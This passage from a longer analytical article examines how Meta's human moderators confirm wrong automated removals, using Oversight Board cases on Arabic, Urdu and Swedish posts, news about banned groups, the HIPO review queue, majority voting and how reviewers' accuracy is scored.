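| Wampum belt | Two classifiers, one of them predicting reach | 2 confirmed, 0 disagreed | Apparently the whole post | About three weeks | Meta, after the Board selected the case |
| Argentine poem | Automated detection of one image | 2 confirmed, 0 disagreed | One image of eight | Up to about five months | Meta's policy experts, after the Board selected the case |
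| Swedish post on domestic violence | Classifier | 7 confirmed, all by the same 2 people | Not stated, but Meta's explanation assumes the whole post | Not published | Meta's experts, after the Board selected the case |
| Swedish "man-hater" post | User reports | Removal upheld by human review | Not stated | Not published | The Board, against Meta's view |
| Three US abortion posts | Hostile speech classifier | 6 confirmed, 1 disagreed | Not stated | Up to about three months | Meta, after the Board selected the cases |

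Leaving out the "man-hater" post, 12 of the 13 reviewers confirmed a wrong flag. These numbers can't establish that the overall error rate is high, because of how posts reach the Oversight Board. The Board did cite the six wrong decisions out of seven on the abortion posts when it raised concerns about high rates of error.

Meta removed each of these posts only after a human reviewer agreed with the flag, and a user can go to the Board only after losing an appeal to Meta. These posts could therefore reach the Board only if both the first and last reviewers failed to recognise the mistake. If two people reviewed a post, both must have confirmed the flag, and if three did, only the middle one can have disagreed. Given how many people reviewed each of the abortion posts, six wrong decisions out of seven was the only possible result. These cases can't show how often reviewers correct wrong flags,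 because they would look the same whether the rate was 5% or 95%.

Meta's restoration figures have the opposite problem, because they leave out wrong removals that reviewers confirm on appeal unless the Board or another source brings them to Meta's attention. In the first quarter of 2023, Meta removed 12.4 million Facebook posts under its rule on violence and incitement or put them behind a warning screen. It later restored about 315,000 of them, or 2.5%, mostly after an appeal.

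The cases are more useful for showing when a second reviewer adds little. Suppose moderators miss 20% of wrong flags. If they miss them at random, because of tiredness or haste, two reviewers will both miss only 4%. But if they always miss the same 20%, because the guidance is misleading or the decisive image is hidden, the second reviewer will miss them all too. The Swedish post and the Argentine poem appear to belong to this second group, and more reviewers who had the same instructions and saw the same content probably wouldn't have prevented the mistakes.

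Meta could measure how often moderators confirm wrong removals of counter-speech, but it would first need a collection of posts that the rules allow. The Board asked for such a test after the wampum belt case. Meta (2023) replied that it had no easily identifiable sample, because reviewers don't usually record why they leave a post up. Recording the reason would take extra time, so they would review fewer posts. Meta's experts would instead have to agree on the correct label for every post in a sufficiently large sample. Meta promised only to assess whether this was feasible.

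## Arabic posts and reviewers who could not read them well

A reviewer who only half understands a post has little basis for overruling the person or system that flagged it. This is a particular risk with Arabic because people post in its spoken dialects, which differ widely. Arabic was also Facebook's third most common language in 2021, according to Arab News' *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*.

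The Oversight Board has traced individual reviews of two Arabic posts. Users flagged both posts first, so neither case contains a confirmation error in the strict sense. The cases are still useful because they include information about how well the reviewers knew the language, which the machine-flag cases mostly lack.

### An appeal decided from an automatic translation

On 10 May 2021, hours before an eleven-day war began between Israel and Palestinian armed groups, a Facebook user in Egypt shared a post from Al Jazeera's Arabic page. The post reported that the Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of Hamas, had given Israel until 6pm to withdraw its forces from the al-Aqsa Mosque and a nearby neighbourhood. The user added only the word "Ooh".

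The Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post* decision explains that another user in Egypt reported the post for "terrorism" the same day. An Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa removed it under the rule on dangerous organisations. The user who had shared it appealed, and a reviewer in Southeast Asia who spoke no Arabic but had an automatic translation upheld the removal. Meta blamed a routing error for the choice of reviewer and said it was working on a fix. The user couldn't post for three days, or livestream or advertise for 30.

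Once the Board selected the case, Meta conceded that the post had broken no rule and restored it. Al Jazeera's original had stayed online throughout. As in the wampum belt case, neither reviewer had to record a reason.

The first moderator read Arabic and reached the same wrong verdict, so translation alone does not explain the error. The ultimatum came from a news channel, so it was presumably in the formal Arabic that educated speakers share, not in a dialect the moderator didn't know. Meta also said both reviewers could see the whole post, including the image and both captions.

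Meta's rule is a more likely explanation. At the time, Meta treated quoting a person it had designated as dangerous as support for that person, unless the user made another purpose explicit. "Ooh" doesn't make a purpose explicit. Language experts told the Oversight Board that its meaning varies and that it can be a neutral exclamation. The Board found it "understandable" that moderators working under time pressure might have removed the post.

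A fluent second reviewer might therefore have upheld the removal too. The routing error mattered because it kept the second reviewer from noticing anything in the Arabic that the first had missed. A translation can convey an ultimatum, but it is much less likely to convey the tone of a one-word reaction. Although a person had flagged the post, the appeal also depended on software, because the reviewer could judge the Arabic only through the system's translation.

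### Five fluent reviewers who disagreed

In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arab culture posted images that each showed a word people use to demean men with "effeminate mannerisms". The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the user didn't condone the words, had been called one of them and wanted to reclaim their power. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) decision lists five reviews by five moderators.

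| Review | What prompted it | What the moderator decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A user reported nudity or sexual activity | Left the post up |
| 2 | A user reported sexual solicitation | Removed it as hate speech |
| 3 | The author appealed | Restored it |
| 4 | Another user reported hate speech | Removed it again |
| 5 | The author appealed again | Upheld the removal |

Meta confirmed that all five moderators were fluent in Arabic, yet three of them misjudged a post whose caption stated its purpose in two languages. The first moderator's correct decision is weaker evidence of accurate review, because someone checking a report of nudity may not have considered slurs.

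The third moderator had to decide whether a colleague had been right to call the post hate speech, and concluded that it was allowed. So Meta's instructions didn't make the wrong answer inevitable, whereas they nearly did for the Swedish post about domestic violence. The three others may have been careless, or may have looked at the words and given too little weight to the caption.

Winning the first appeal didn't protect the post for long, because another user's report started a new review. The post's author told the Board that homophobic trolls mass-reported the account's posts. Repeated reports make a wrong removal more likely, even when reviewers are fairly accurate. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly removing a post and they judge independently, five reviews will lead to its removal 67% of the time.

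A Meta employee then happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. A team at Meta decided that the post was allowed and restored it before the Oversight Board selected the case. The Board pointed out that this route catches only mistakes that Meta's staff come across, so it is less likely to help users who don't post in English. Wrong removals in Arabic are therefore probably underrepresented among the errors that Meta corrects this way.

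Moderators who are fluent in Arabic can also disagree about whether a word is a slur because they come from different places. Meta keeps separate slur lists for different markets, which it defines by country and by language or dialect, and it had routed this post to its Arabic and Maghreb markets. After the Board took the case, Meta reassessed one of the words and deleted it from the Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, the western part of North Africa.

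### Why Meta keeps its guidance in English

Meta's detailed instructions for moderators exist only in English. The Board thought that they often relied on the structures of American English, which may not apply in Arabic, and recommended that Meta translate them into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal version of the language. Meta refused, explaining in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures of Derogatory Words in Arabic* that all its reviewers are fluent in English and that the guidance changes so often that translations could lag behind it or be unreliable. Meta also said that a single English version, with additional lists of local terms, would keep enforcement consistent around the world.

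The worry about delay is reasonable, because a moderator with last month's Arabic instructions could make mistakes that a colleague with this month's English ones would avoid. But using the same English instructions everywhere doesn't ensure accuracy, since a misleading instruction can produce the same wrong decision everywhere. A moderator who is fluent in English may also be unable to apply an English explanation of irony or reclaimed slurs to an Arabic sentence. It isn't clear that a translation would have saved this post, since at least one moderator judged it correctly with the English guidance.

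Another of Meta's instructions probably matters more. If a post contains a listed slur and the context is lacking, reviewers are told to "err towards considering the content violating". A reviewer who doesn't understand the dialect will often miss context that a local reader would see at once, and the instruction then leads them to remove the post whether or not they trust the flag.

When a post contains a slur in a different language from the rest of the text, Meta's review tool highlights the slur as potentially violating, even if it is on another market's list. Software may therefore influence a reviewer's judgment even when a user reported the post.

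### BSR's review of May 2021

In the Al Jazeera case, the Board asked for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including through automation. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). For its September 2022 report on the May 2021 conflict, BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users and reviewed internal data and individual cases.

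BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, but found no sign that anyone intended this. Meta's software also detected potential violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. BSR attributed this largely to American law on terrorist organisations and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. More machine flags give reviewers more opportunities to confirm a wrong one, so Arabic speakers could lose more posts this way even if their reviewers were as accurate as the Hebrew ones.

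BSR suggested two causes for the wrong removals and asked Meta to investigate them. Arabic classifiers may have made more mistakes with Palestinian Arabic than with other dialects, and posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. Only the second cause concerns human review, because reviewers who don't understand a post's dialect would be less able to notice a wrong flag. The Al Jazeera appeal shows that Meta sent at least one Arabic post to the wrong reviewer, but BSR didn't establish how often this happened.

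BSR didn't publish error rates either, because Meta's internal data wasn't reliable enough to disclose in detail. Its report therefore can't show what share of the wrong removals a person had confirmed. BSR also had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts actually broke the rules. If Arabic speakers wrote more posts that came close to breaking them, for instance because Hamas governed Gaza and people discussed it as their government, they could have more posts wrongly removed per user even if moderation was equally accurate in both languages.

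The two suspected causes may reinforce each other. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers had probably learned mistakes from reviewers who lacked linguistic and cultural knowledge. If moderators from elsewhere regularly mistook a Palestinian expression for a threat, the classifier would learn to flag it. Meta would then send the next post containing the expression to another moderator from the same pool, who would agree with the flag and reinforce the mistake.

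The number of cases also rose as much as tenfold on the worst days, and Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers to handle them. This presumably made it harder to hold posts for reviewers who could read them well. Reviewers also had less time for each post, so even the errors of well-matched reviewers from that month may reflect the crisis more than ordinary practice.

A mistake with the hashtag #AlAqsa had a different cause. According to BSR, a worker in Meta's outsourced operations took terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, a militant group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Meta's systems then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to refer to one of Islam's holiest sites. As with the Colombian police cartoon, a person made the original mistake and software repeated it, so no reviewer was confirming a machine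 flag.

### Whose error was the 77%?

WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* cites an internal Facebook document from December 2020, leaked in 2021, which said that the algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic flagged posts wrongly 77% of the time. A Facebook spokesperson said that the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

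An Associated Press story, *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021), instead attributes the 77% to moderators, many of them Moroccans who struggled with other dialects.

If the algorithms made the errors, the figure doesn't show whether reviewers caught them. If moderators made them, people were wrong about most of the Arabic posts they judged to be terrorist content, but software may not have flagged those posts first. The two news stories don't give enough detail to show which reading is right. WIRED's version is safer to use here because it doesn't assume a failure by reviewers that the document may not describe.

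On that version, 77% is the share of flagged posts that were flagged wrongly, not the share of harmless Arabic posts that Facebook removed, so precision was 23%. WIRED unfairly called this worse than a coin flip. If one post in 1,000 is terrorist content, only about 0.1% of posts flagged by coin flip would be terrorist content, so the software's precision was about 230 times as high.

But a queue of such flags would be dangerous if reviewers agreed with every one. They would be wrong 77% of the time, compared with 27% in the invented queue from the first section. A reviewer who understood the posts would soon learn to distrust the software, but one who couldn't follow the dialect might never find out how often it was wrong.

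The AP story, in the version Arab News carried, also says that Facebook had found errors in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. This would be more encouraging about human review, because someone recognised those mistakes after an appeal. However, *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* reports something narrower, that nearly half of the disabled advertiser accounts whose owners appealed had been disabled by mistake. The two stories may be describing the same result. Neither establishes whether ordinary reviewers or specialists found the errors.

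Another leaked document, from 2021, warned that the company had very few moderators for the Arabic dialects of Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Libya, NZ Herald reported. The shortage makes misrouting more plausible for posts from those countries, because the company may have had no available moderator who knew the dialect. The warning doesn't include how many wrong flags reviewers confirmed as a result.

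### A word that Meta told reviewers to remove

Many Arabic posts in this period may have been removed unjustly even though nobody misapplied the rules. The word "shaheed" is often translated as "martyr", but it has several meanings. It accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms, according to the Oversight Board's 2023 announcement of its inquiry into the term. Meta had asked for the inquiry and acknowledged that its approach might cause significant over-enforcement.

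Meta's policy required reviewers to treat "shaheed" as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals. A reviewer who understood both the post and the policy would still remove a neutral news report that used the word for such a person. In March 2024, the Oversight Board found that the policy disproportionately restricted free expression and called on Meta to end the blanket ban.

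Meta tested the change on real posts and agreed to it in July 2024, as it explained in *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*. Meta would remove such a reference only if the post broke another rule or contained a signal of violence: an image of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a mention of an attack or other event on Meta's list.

Reviewers could still make one kind of error under the old policy. Meta said that it didn't ban the word "shaheed" on its own or when used for people who weren't on the list, so a family could use it for a dead civilian relative. To judge such a post, a reviewer had to know who the dead person was, which takes local knowledge more than vocabulary. If a classifier flagged the post because of the word and a reviewer agreed, that was a confirmation error. Meta has acknowledged removing posts that never supported terrorism, but its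 response to the Board doesn't separate removals that the policy required from those in which a reviewer misidentified the person.

The new policy might be easier for a reviewer with weak Arabic to apply, because recognising a photograph of a rifle takes no Arabic. Judging statements of intent and references to attacks still requires someone who can read the post.

### Asking Arabic speakers to judge deleted posts

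In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen asked Arab Facebook users to submit posts that the platform had deleted and that had led to restrictions on their accounts. They began collecting posts on 23 May 2021, received 588 responses, and kept the 448 that included the full text and enough detail. Ten Arab annotators judged each post against Facebook's published rules, and separately gave their own opinion on whether it should stay up.

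About 60% of the annotators thought that the posts broke no rule, and 71% saw no need to moderate them. The annotators applied the public rules as they understood them, while moderators also had confidential instructions, some of them stricter, such as the one on "shaheed". A disagreement could therefore mean that the moderator was wrong or that the annotator didn't know the rule. A University of Edinburgh summary, *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025), goes too far in presenting these figures as a finding that more than half of the posts should have stayed up.

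About two thirds of the respondents, roughly 300, had appealed, and only 16 of them, or about 5%, got the restriction lifted. If even half of the removals were wrong, Facebook reversed very few of the wrong ones.

This success rate is probably too low. The survey asked for deleted posts, so people who had already won their posts back had less reason to take part. It spread from one researcher's Facebook account during a public campaign against the platform's moderation, and 93% of respondents called Facebook "highly biased". Magdy and colleagues do not separate the appeals Facebook refused from those it ignored, and the survey did not record whether software or a person had removed each post. Reviewers may therefore have wrongly confirmed automated removals in some of the roughly 284 failed appeals, but other appeals may never have reached a reviewer.

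### Dialect routing since 2024

Meta acted on BSR's recommendation about dialects three and a half years after the conflict that BSR examined. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) said that in November 2024 it had launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritises it for the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta's internal assessment had concluded that such routing would make moderation of serious violations in Arabic more precise.

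The company wrote that it expected fewer errors, but it gave no figures from before or after the launch. It also didn't say whether it routes appeals the same way as first reviews. If it doesn't, a user could still lose an appeal the way the Egyptian user did.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much better routing could help. Suppose reviewers who know the dialect recognise 70% of wrong flags and reviewers who don't recognise 20%. If half of the wrongly flagged posts reach someone who knows the dialect, reviewers catch 45 out of 100. If 90% do, they would catch 65, and the number of wrong flags they confirm would fall from 55 to 35. Better routing can't prevent mistakes by reviewers who understand the language, such as the three who removed the post about reclaimed slurs.

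The routing also relies on software to recognise the dialect, and short posts offer few clues. Half of the deleted posts that Magdy and colleagues collected had 11 words or fewer. If the dialect detector does worst on the same dialects as the classifiers, the posts that most need a knowledgeable reviewer will be the hardest to route correctly. Meta told the Board in 2024 that it deliberately asks people to review content on which its models perform less well, so the problem may be larger than it looks.

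People outside Meta would need accuracy figures by dialect, or at least by language, to check whether dialect routing works. Meta audits its moderators' decisions, and in 2024 it said it had begun measuring accuracy separately for different types of violation of its rule on dangerous organisations. But it declined to publish performance assessments by language or region, citing "a number of limitations" that it didn't explain.

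## News reports that mention banned groups

Meta removed the Egyptian user's shared Al Jazeera post under its rule on dangerous organisations, which also catches ordinary journalism in other languages. Meta keeps a list of organisations and people it considers dangerous, sorted into three tiers, and enforces the rule most strictly for Tier 1, which includes terrorist, hate and criminal organisations. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes the rule as it stood that year. Meta removed praise, "substantive support" and representation of Tier 1 groups. Praise included speaking positively about a group, giving it a sense of achievement, defending its violence or siding with its ideology. Users could still report on a group, condemn it or discuss it neutrally, but Meta removed the post by default if they didn't make that intention clear.

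The ban and the exception overlap because a truthful report can make a group look better. For example, a newspaper report that a listed group has released hostages gives readers a reason to think slightly better of the group. Meta told the Board that the exception covers reports like this, and that anyone can use it, not only journalists. But Meta didn't explain this in its instructions to reviewers. The instructions didn't define "reporting on", and they defined praise more broadly than the public rule did, as content that "makes people think more positively about" a listed group.

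A classifier can also easily confuse reporting with praise. A news report and a propaganda post about the same announcement contain the same names and often the same quotation, so software that relies mainly on names and phrases will give them similar scores. They differ in who is speaking and why, which may be clear only from the page that published the post or from a linked article. The Board doesn't describe how Meta trained its classifier, so this explanation for wrong flags is likely but not established.

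The Board had asked whether the training data for the video classifiers that enforce this rule included varied enough examples of support for listed groups. Meta later reviewed the data and reported that it covered a broad range of countries and types of violation. To tell support from journalism, a classifier would also need many examples of journalism.

### A report about girls' schools

On 20 January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on Facebook that the Taliban's spokesman, Zabiullah Mujahid, had promised that schools and colleges for girls and women in Afghanistan would open on 21 March. They did not open as promised. The newspaper has the largest circulation of any Urdu paper in India, but its Facebook page had about 14,000 followers, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for Mention of the Taliban in news reporting*. The post received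 about 300 views.

In the Taliban case, a Facebook user clicked "report post" but never completed the complaint. The click triggered a classifier, which assessed the post as a potential violation and sent it to a human reviewer. Because the classifier flagged the post, the case counts as a confirmation error, even though a user's action triggered the classifier. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta described a company-wide shift from automated detection towards user reports. The Taliban case suggests that this shift won't necessarily eliminate automated flags.

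An Urdu-speaking reviewer decided that the post praised the Taliban and removed it the same day. The page's administrator appealed on 21 January, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer also found a violation.

Meta treats every violation of this rule as severe. It gave the page and the administrator each one standard strike and one severe strike. The administrator couldn't publish new public content for three days, and a longer restriction barred livestreaming and advertising.

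After the failed appeal, Meta's systems placed the post in the High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO) queue, which is meant to catch mistaken removals, but nobody reviewed it there. Meta said that other posts had higher priority scores and that it had limited capacity to review posts in Urdu. Fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers worked on the queue, and they also had other review work. That figure is from mid-2022, months after Meta restored the post, so the number in January may have been different. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many Urdu posts were waiting.

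Meta restored the post on 25 February, 36 days after removing it, because the Board had selected the case. Meta also cancelled the strikes and the longer restriction, but the administrator had already served the three-day restriction.

Both reviewers spoke Urdu, so a language barrier doesn't explain this error, though it may explain some of the Arabic ones. Meta couldn't explain the error because reviewers had recorded only that the post contained praise, not why they thought so. The Oversight Board found the mistake understandable. News that the Taliban intended to reopen girls' schools would arguably make people think more positively about the group, which fitted Meta's internal definition of praise. Meta also preferred reviewers not to infer a user's intent, and newspapers don't normally state that they are reporting the news. The reviewers could easily have reached the same verdict without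 considering the machine flag, so their agreement is weak evidence that they deferred to it.

Temporary exceptions made the rule even harder to follow. From late August to 3 September 2021, Meta let users post the Taliban's public statements without reporting on, condemning or neutrally discussing them, according to internal documents that journalists obtained. That exception would presumably have covered the newspaper's post however Meta's reviewers understood "reporting", but it had expired four and a half months before the newspaper published the post.

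The newspaper's page had also been left out of an update to cross-check, Meta's programme of additional reviews for posts whose mistaken removal would be especially harmful. About 660,000 users and other entities qualified for some form of list-based review in October 2021, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Some news outlets are on a list that guarantees a review by Meta's own employees before a post comes down. The newspaper, India's largest in Urdu, was not on that list in January 2022, and the Board thought that Meta would probably not have removed the post if it had been.

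### Guidance that went missing

Reviewers in the Taliban case had an instruction that was too broad, while those in an earlier case, *Öcalan's Isolation*, lacked guidance that would have protected the post. Facebook had written that guidance in 2017, partly because of concern about Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). It let users discuss the prison conditions of people on Facebook's list. According to the Oversight Board (2021), Facebook accidentally left the guidance out when it moved to a new review system in 2018, and discovered the omission only after the Board had selected the case.

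The case concerned an Instagram post that encouraged people to discuss his solitary confinement. Medya News reported that Facebook removed the post and, after an appeal, told the user again that it broke the rule against supporting dangerous organisations. That reply doesn't prove that a person decided the appeal.

Facebook restored the post on 23 April 2021. It explained in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding the Support of Abdullah Ӧcalan* (2021) that it had "not properly applied" an existing policy. The guidance had been missing from the review system for about three years, which suggests that the error was not simply a reviewer's mistake.

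The Oversight Board concluded that Facebook should not have removed the post, even with the guidance missing, because the user hadn't advocated violence or expressed support for the PKK or Öcalan's ideology. A careful reviewer might have left the post up. But a second reviewer would also have lacked the guidance, and three years of decisions made without it could have trained Meta's classifiers to flag similar posts. Meta says it committed in August 2021 to restoring the guidance.

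### Other news posts that Meta restored

The Oversight Board's summary decisions include several more news posts that Meta removed under this rule and restored after the Board asked about them. Two concern al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia. In July 2023, a Facebook user who appeared to be a news outlet posted a photo of soldiers with apparently captured military equipment at their feet, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Mention of Al-Shabaab* (2024). Its caption, quoted in Meta's *Mention of Al-Shabaab Bundle* (2023), reported that the army and local residents had "killed two Al Shabaab". The other post showed a pillar with the group's emblem, and its caption described terrorists coming "out of their holes".

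Neither caption in the Oversight Board's *Mention of Al-Shabaab* (2023) reads like praise. The Board saw both cases as examples of over-enforcement in countries with armed conflicts. Meta also made this kind of mistake with English-language news about the United States. The Board's *Proud Boys news article* (2024) concerns two posts that linked to a report on the criminal sentencing of members of the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. In the Board's *Washington Post article on Israel-Palestine* (2024), the removed post linked to an article about the chronology of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

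A more recent case began in May 2025, when a verified journalist posted a clip from a news report about an international conference on Somalia. According to the Oversight Board, the clip showed the journalist interviewing people and included footage of al-Shabaab's leaders and flags. Meta's *Journalistic Video on Somalia’s Future* (2025) confirms that the company removed the video in error. The case shows that even a verified journalist's news footage could be wrongly removed, but not how common such errors still were.

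The flags may have triggered that removal, since Meta also keeps a list of banned symbols. In a separate case, the Board asked Meta to build a system that detects when a symbol is causing a spike in wrong removals. Meta replied that it already had such alerts for its matching banks, and that at the end of 2025 it was still in the early stages of assessing the recommendation.

These summary decisions are weaker evidence about reviewers than the Taliban case. Meta wrote that it removed the Somali conference video "upon initial review", which could mean review by a person or by software. The cases show how readily Meta's moderation as a whole mistakes news for support, but there is no record of who made each decision, so none of them clearly shows a reviewer confirming a wrong automated removal.

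### How Meta chooses removals to check again

HIPO starts with software that looks for posts Meta may have removed wrongly. A second program, the ranker, gives each post a priority score. Meta told the Oversight Board that the score depends on how sensitive or popular the topic is, how likely the removal is to be a mistake, how many views the post would probably get, and who posted it. Contractors review posts in order of priority, as capacity allows. If they find that a post is allowed, Meta restores it, and software can also restore matching posts.

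The Board thought that the Taliban report should have scored highly because it came from a news outlet and concerned a matter of public interest. Its small audience probably counted against it. Meta's descriptions don't include the weights, but suppose the ranker multiplied the chance of a mistake by the expected number of views. A newspaper post with a 90% chance of having been wrongly removed and 300 expected views would score 270. A celebrity's post with a 5% chance and 100,000 expected views would score 5,000 and be reviewed first, even though Meta had probably removed it correctly. This could be a sensible use of scarce reviewers, since a mistake about the celebrity's post affects far more people, but it would leave small news outlets at the back of the queue.

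Ranking removals by their estimated chance of being a mistake could also disadvantage posts whose removal reviewers wrongly confirmed. If the ranker uses earlier decisions as evidence, agreement between two reviewers would lower that estimate and move the post further back in the queue. The errors that human review had already missed would then be the least likely to be caught.

Even when a post reaches the front of the review queue, reviewers may repeat the mistake, as they did with the Swedish post about domestic violence.

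The Board recommended adding reviewers to the queue and checking whether the ranker was sensitive enough to news. Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet* (2022) that it was testing ways to pool reviewers across its mistake-prevention systems in ten languages, including Urdu. Meta (2023) then reported "a multifold increase in HIPO overturns" at launch and extended the new system worldwide.

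The increase in overturns is the best public evidence that changes to HIPO helped, and it probably means that more users got their posts back. But Meta gave no numbers, and overturns can increase without the ranker getting better at finding mistakes. For example, if reviewers went from reversing 100 of 1,000 removals to reversing 400 of 4,000, overturns would quadruple, but the share of checked removals that were wrong would still be 10%. The increase also doesn't show what share of all wrong removals the queue catches.

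Meta marked the recommendation on capacity as complete, but in February 2023 it was still reviewing how well the ranker prioritised mistakes. It also hadn't measured how accurately reviewers applied the reporting exception, because that work depended on an unfinished revision of the policy. Meta was considering a tag for reviewers to mark posts they had left up because of the exception.

### More votes on the same post

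Another Meta system, Dynamic Multi-Review, has more reviewers judge a post after the first decision and follows the majority. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how many views the post has, how quickly it is spreading and how much harm it could do. Meta lists potential violations of the rule on dangerous organisations as an example of possible harm, so news reports flagged under this rule could get extra reviews, though a post with 300 views might not.

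Whether extra votes help depends on how likely each reviewer is to recognise the mistake. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that reviewers judge independently.

| Chance that one reviewer recognises a wrong flag | Chance that a majority of three does | Chance that a majority of five does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |

Majority voting corrects occasional careless mistakes, but it makes the outcome worse if most reviewers would misjudge the post. The Taliban report may belong in the top row, because the instructions made "praise" a natural answer. The five moderators who judged the Arabic post about reclaimed slurs would also have voted against it, three to two.

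Meta credits Dynamic Multi-Review with fewer wrong removals. In March 2025, Meta's cross-check teams asked the Board how to extend additional review to more users. In *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2025) wrote for Meta that this led to further investment in the system, "reducing over-enforcement at scale". Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) also presents greater use of the system as a way to improve accuracy. But neither Turner's summary nor Meta's description of how the system works includes its error rates, so there is no way to check whether the additional votes corrected more mistakes than they confirmed.

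Users could also help Meta find these mistakes. In a 2021 case, the Board recommended that appeals based on an exception to a rule get priority for human review. A newspaper could then state in its appeal that it was reporting the news, and a person would review the appeal sooner. That reviewer would also need a clear definition of reporting. Meta was still assessing the idea as of its report on the second half of 2025.

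## What moderators see, are told and are scored on

A reviewer who gives an automated flag no weight can still confirm it when it is wrong. Meta's at-scale reviewers often have only seconds for a post, and their instructions favour removal in some doubtful cases. They don't have to explain their decisions, and Meta checks those decisions against a reference answer that may contain the same mistake.

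### Seconds per decision

In its decision on the two Swedish posts, the Oversight Board worried that at-scale reviewers had little time, "often mere seconds", to make complex judgments. It gave no measured average, so the remark is only a rough guide to typical review times.

Haste probably leads reviewers to uphold wrong removals more often than to restore posts that break the rules. In the first Swedish post, the sentence about men who "murder, rape and abuse women" was easy to spot, but the evidence that the post was allowed was spread across the rest of it. A reviewer who stops at the first apparent violation will miss such evidence. The classifier has often reacted to the same striking words, so a hurried reviewer will tend to repeat its mistake.

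More time doesn't help if the reviewer can't see the relevant context, as with the Argentine poem, or isn't allowed to use it.

### When reviewers may consider intent

Several of Meta's exceptions depend on why someone wrote a post, for example to condemn or reclaim a slur. But Meta told the Board in 2023 that it didn't require at-scale reviewers "to infer intent or guess at what someone 'is really saying'". It argued that guessing at intent in hate speech cases invites subjectivity, bias and unequal enforcement.

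In January 2025, Meta clarified that a post containing a slur qualifies for an exception only if the user's intent is clear. The Oversight Board asked how reviewers could apply this if they weren't supposed to infer intent. Meta saw no contradiction, because reviewers could consider intent when it was "clear on the face of the content". It gave the example of a user writing "I denounce the use of" a particular slur.

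People rarely state their purpose when they use irony, quotation or poetry, and the Board doubted that reviewers were really free to consider intent. Meta conceded that the case of the first Swedish post did "not fit neatly into its policies" and that at-scale reviewers can struggle with such statements unless they read the context carefully. It still expected them to see that the post was allowed.

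The rule on intent can lead reviewers to confirm a large share of wrong flags even if none of them trusts the software. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 100 posts. Reviewers can see that 30 are allowed, misread 10 as clear violations and are unsure about the other 60. If they are told to remove posts when in doubt, they confirm 70 of the wrong flags, whereas the same reviewers would confirm only 10 if told to leave those posts up. The more lenient instruction would also leave more real hate speech online.

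The rule doesn't explain every error. The wampum belt artist stated the post's purpose almost as plainly as in Meta's example, and two reviewers still removed the post.

### Decisions without reasons

Meta doesn't require moderators to record their reasoning, as the Oversight Board noted in the Al Jazeera case, so it can't easily tell whether a reviewer confirmed a wrong removal because they trusted the flag, misread the post or followed a bad instruction.

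Written reasons wouldn't fully solve this, since few reviewers would write that they agreed because the software seemed confident. But such reasons could reveal careless agreement. If the reviewer of the wampum belt post had needed to name the group it attacked and quote the attack, they would have had trouble filling in the form, and trying to might have prevented the mistake.

### How agreement can improve a reviewer's score

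Meta has a team that monitors the accuracy of review decisions. In its 2023 reply about the first Swedish post, Meta said audits keep its accuracy metrics in line with "the source of truth". A decision is therefore accurate if it matches a reference answer. Meta didn't say there who decides the reference answer or what happens to a moderator who often disagrees with it. It also gave no accuracy target or daily quota, so the reply doesn't show how much pressure moderators are under.

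An auditor who follows the same guidance as the reviewer can catch careless mistakes but not flaws in the guidance. The Board thought the guidance on the first Swedish post made the right decision almost impossible. An auditor who followed that guidance would have recorded an error against a reviewer who left the post up.

Scoring can discourage independent judgment even if the auditor is always right. Suppose a queue holds 1,000 flagged posts, of which 950 break the rules and 50 don't. One reviewer agrees with every flag. Another reads each post and recognises 80% of the allowed posts, but mistakes 6% of the violations for allowed ones.

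| | Agrees with every flag | Judges each post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations left up, out of 950 | 0 | 57 |
| Innocent posts removed, out of 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Share of removals that are correct (precision) | 95.0% | 98.9% |

The reviewer who always agrees with the software gets the higher accuracy score, and only that reviewer would meet a 95% target. This depends on the software being right more often than the reviewer who judges each post. In the invented queue from the first section, where 27% of the flags are wrong, the reviewer who judges each post would score about 90% and the one who always agrees would score only 73%. Meta puts probable violations near the front of its queues, so always agreeing is more likely to earn the higher score there.

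The better reviewer scores higher on precision in this example, but both can score well. Meta (2022) described its precision on hate speech as "consistently very high" and promised to share the figures with the Board confidentially. Precision of 95% would fit that description even if reviewers had confirmed every wrong flag.

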